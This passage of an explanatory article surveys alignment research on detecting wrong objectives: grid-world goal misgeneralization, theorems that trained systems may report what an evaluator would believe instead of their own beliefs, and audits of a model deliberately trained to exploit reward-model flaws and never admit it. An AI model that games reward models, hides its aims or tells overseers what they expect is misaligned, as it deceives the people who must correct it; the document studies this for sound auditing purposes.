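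Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three simple grid worlds. With ordinary training, agents in two of them pursued the wrong goal until about 10 percent of the training levels revealed the difference between that goal and the right one. In the third, 1 percent was enough to prevent the problem. Most of the regret-based methods worked with smaller shares. The best one could edit levels and was given the highest possible score in each. It prevented the problem in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

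When no training level was revealing, success depended on whether the opponent's edits could create a level that was. Similarly, a search for contrasts depends on whether its map generator can produce lava.

The search also depends on a good estimate of regret. Outside simple games, nobody knows the best possible score, so a program may use the agent's best score so far in a level instead. In one of the grid worlds, agents collected keys to open chests. The levels that could reveal a wrong objective had many keys but few chests, so agents seldom got a high score by luck. The program therefore underestimated the agents' regret in those levels, and the method that edited levels did worse than ordinary training.

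This work is limited in what it can do for a wrong objective because it assumes that the system can train in the revealing situations once the opponent finds them, and that the reward there is correct. If a designer trained the lava robot on A in this way, its behavior would not improve, because driving through the lava has zero regret under A. Minimax regret therefore remedies only goal misgeneralization. To catch a misspecified reward, the program has to search for situations where rival objectives disagree, and a person has to say which behavior is right.

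A revealing situation may also appear only after a system has been running for a while. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, and it could pick up shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always around, so shields were useful. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept favoring shields over apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes didn't have this problem. A contrast that shows only the first few moves could miss such a difference even in the right environment.

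### Differences the overseer can't see

Suppose an engineer trains an AI system to say whether code is correct, and labels every training example accurately. The goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" fit this training equally well. They lead to different answers only when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Friedl and colleagues use this example to explain *goal-environment ambiguity*. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both under all the conditions available for training. More data from those conditions can't distinguish the goals, and neither can a contrast, because the two systems give the same answers.

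The two goals would lead the AI to give different answers about code with a subtle bug, but the engineer can't judge which answer is right. The AI would report that the code is broken under the correct goal and that it is fine under the wrong one, and the engineer agrees with the second answer. If the program assumes that the engineer is right 95 percent of the time and starts with both goals equally likely, this contrast lowers the probability of the correct goal from 50 to 5 percent.

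*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is about training a system to report honestly what it believes, including things its developers can't check. Friedl and colleagues prove two results about such training:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, a fully capable system will report what the evaluator would believe instead of what it believes itself. Doing so earns more reward than honesty.
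- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions, training may still produce a system that reports what the evaluator would believe.

The second result assumes that training evaluates only the system's behavior, not what happens inside it, and that it does not favor any of the systems that are fully capable under the training conditions over the others. Real training methods do tend to favor some solutions, which could make dishonesty more or less likely. The theorem shows that dishonesty is possible but does not give its probability.

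Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables and understand each question the same way. An advanced system might have concepts that people lack, and then it would be hard even to define an honest answer.

One way around the result is to make the hidden fact visible. Friedl and colleagues use the example of Neptune, whose existence astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed it directly through a telescope in September 1846. Similarly, a contrast about code could require the answer "broken" to come with an input that makes the program fail, which the engineer can run. Many questions have no such test, though, and Friedl and colleagues doubt that people will ever be able to observe everything they want to ask about.

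The other way is to stop relying on behavior alone. Friedl and colleagues suggest getting some of the feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, but their paper doesn't test this.

### An aim that nobody listed

A trained model may pursue an objective that no one has hypothesized. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a model that researchers built to have such an objective. They invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about them, and trained it to exploit 47. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models. The researchers also trained it never to admit this objective.

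A contrast between a helpful omelette recipe and a cautious one would not have revealed the model's aim, because neither objective calls for chocolate. If the overseer had also seen the recipe the model wrote without steering, they could have noticed the chocolate, but they still would not have known why it was there.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden aim, and the one that didn't was the only team without access to the training data. One successful team needed 90 minutes of one researcher's time. It used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's activations into more interpretable features, and found a feature connected with flaws in reward models. Searching the training data with the same prompt worked equally well, so the team could have made that discovery without examining the model's internals.

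The features were more useful for explaining why the model added chocolate to its omelette recipe. A search for similar training documents found only other recipes, but some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about flaws in reward models. The researchers switched these features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and one model. In this case, a small part of the training data explained the whole problem, which may not be true of an aim that develops by accident.

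*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a later test with three planted aims in each of two models, including promoting an invented dessert brand and defending Ptolemy's theory of planetary motion. The internal features the researchers identified were on average 5.2 to 21.8 times as active in answers that showed the aim as in ordinary answers. Suppressing these features removed the behavior completely. But the researchers already knew which prompts would bring out each aim, and an overseer facing an unknown aim would have to find those prompts first.

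Chen and colleagues point out that audits typically check a model against a list of values chosen in advance or look for a single known objective. Their method, Obj-Disco, can find objectives that nobody listed, such as permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts, which a helpfulness reward model encouraged. When an audit finds a new objective, a designer can turn it into a contrast, but the auditors still may not know whether there are others.
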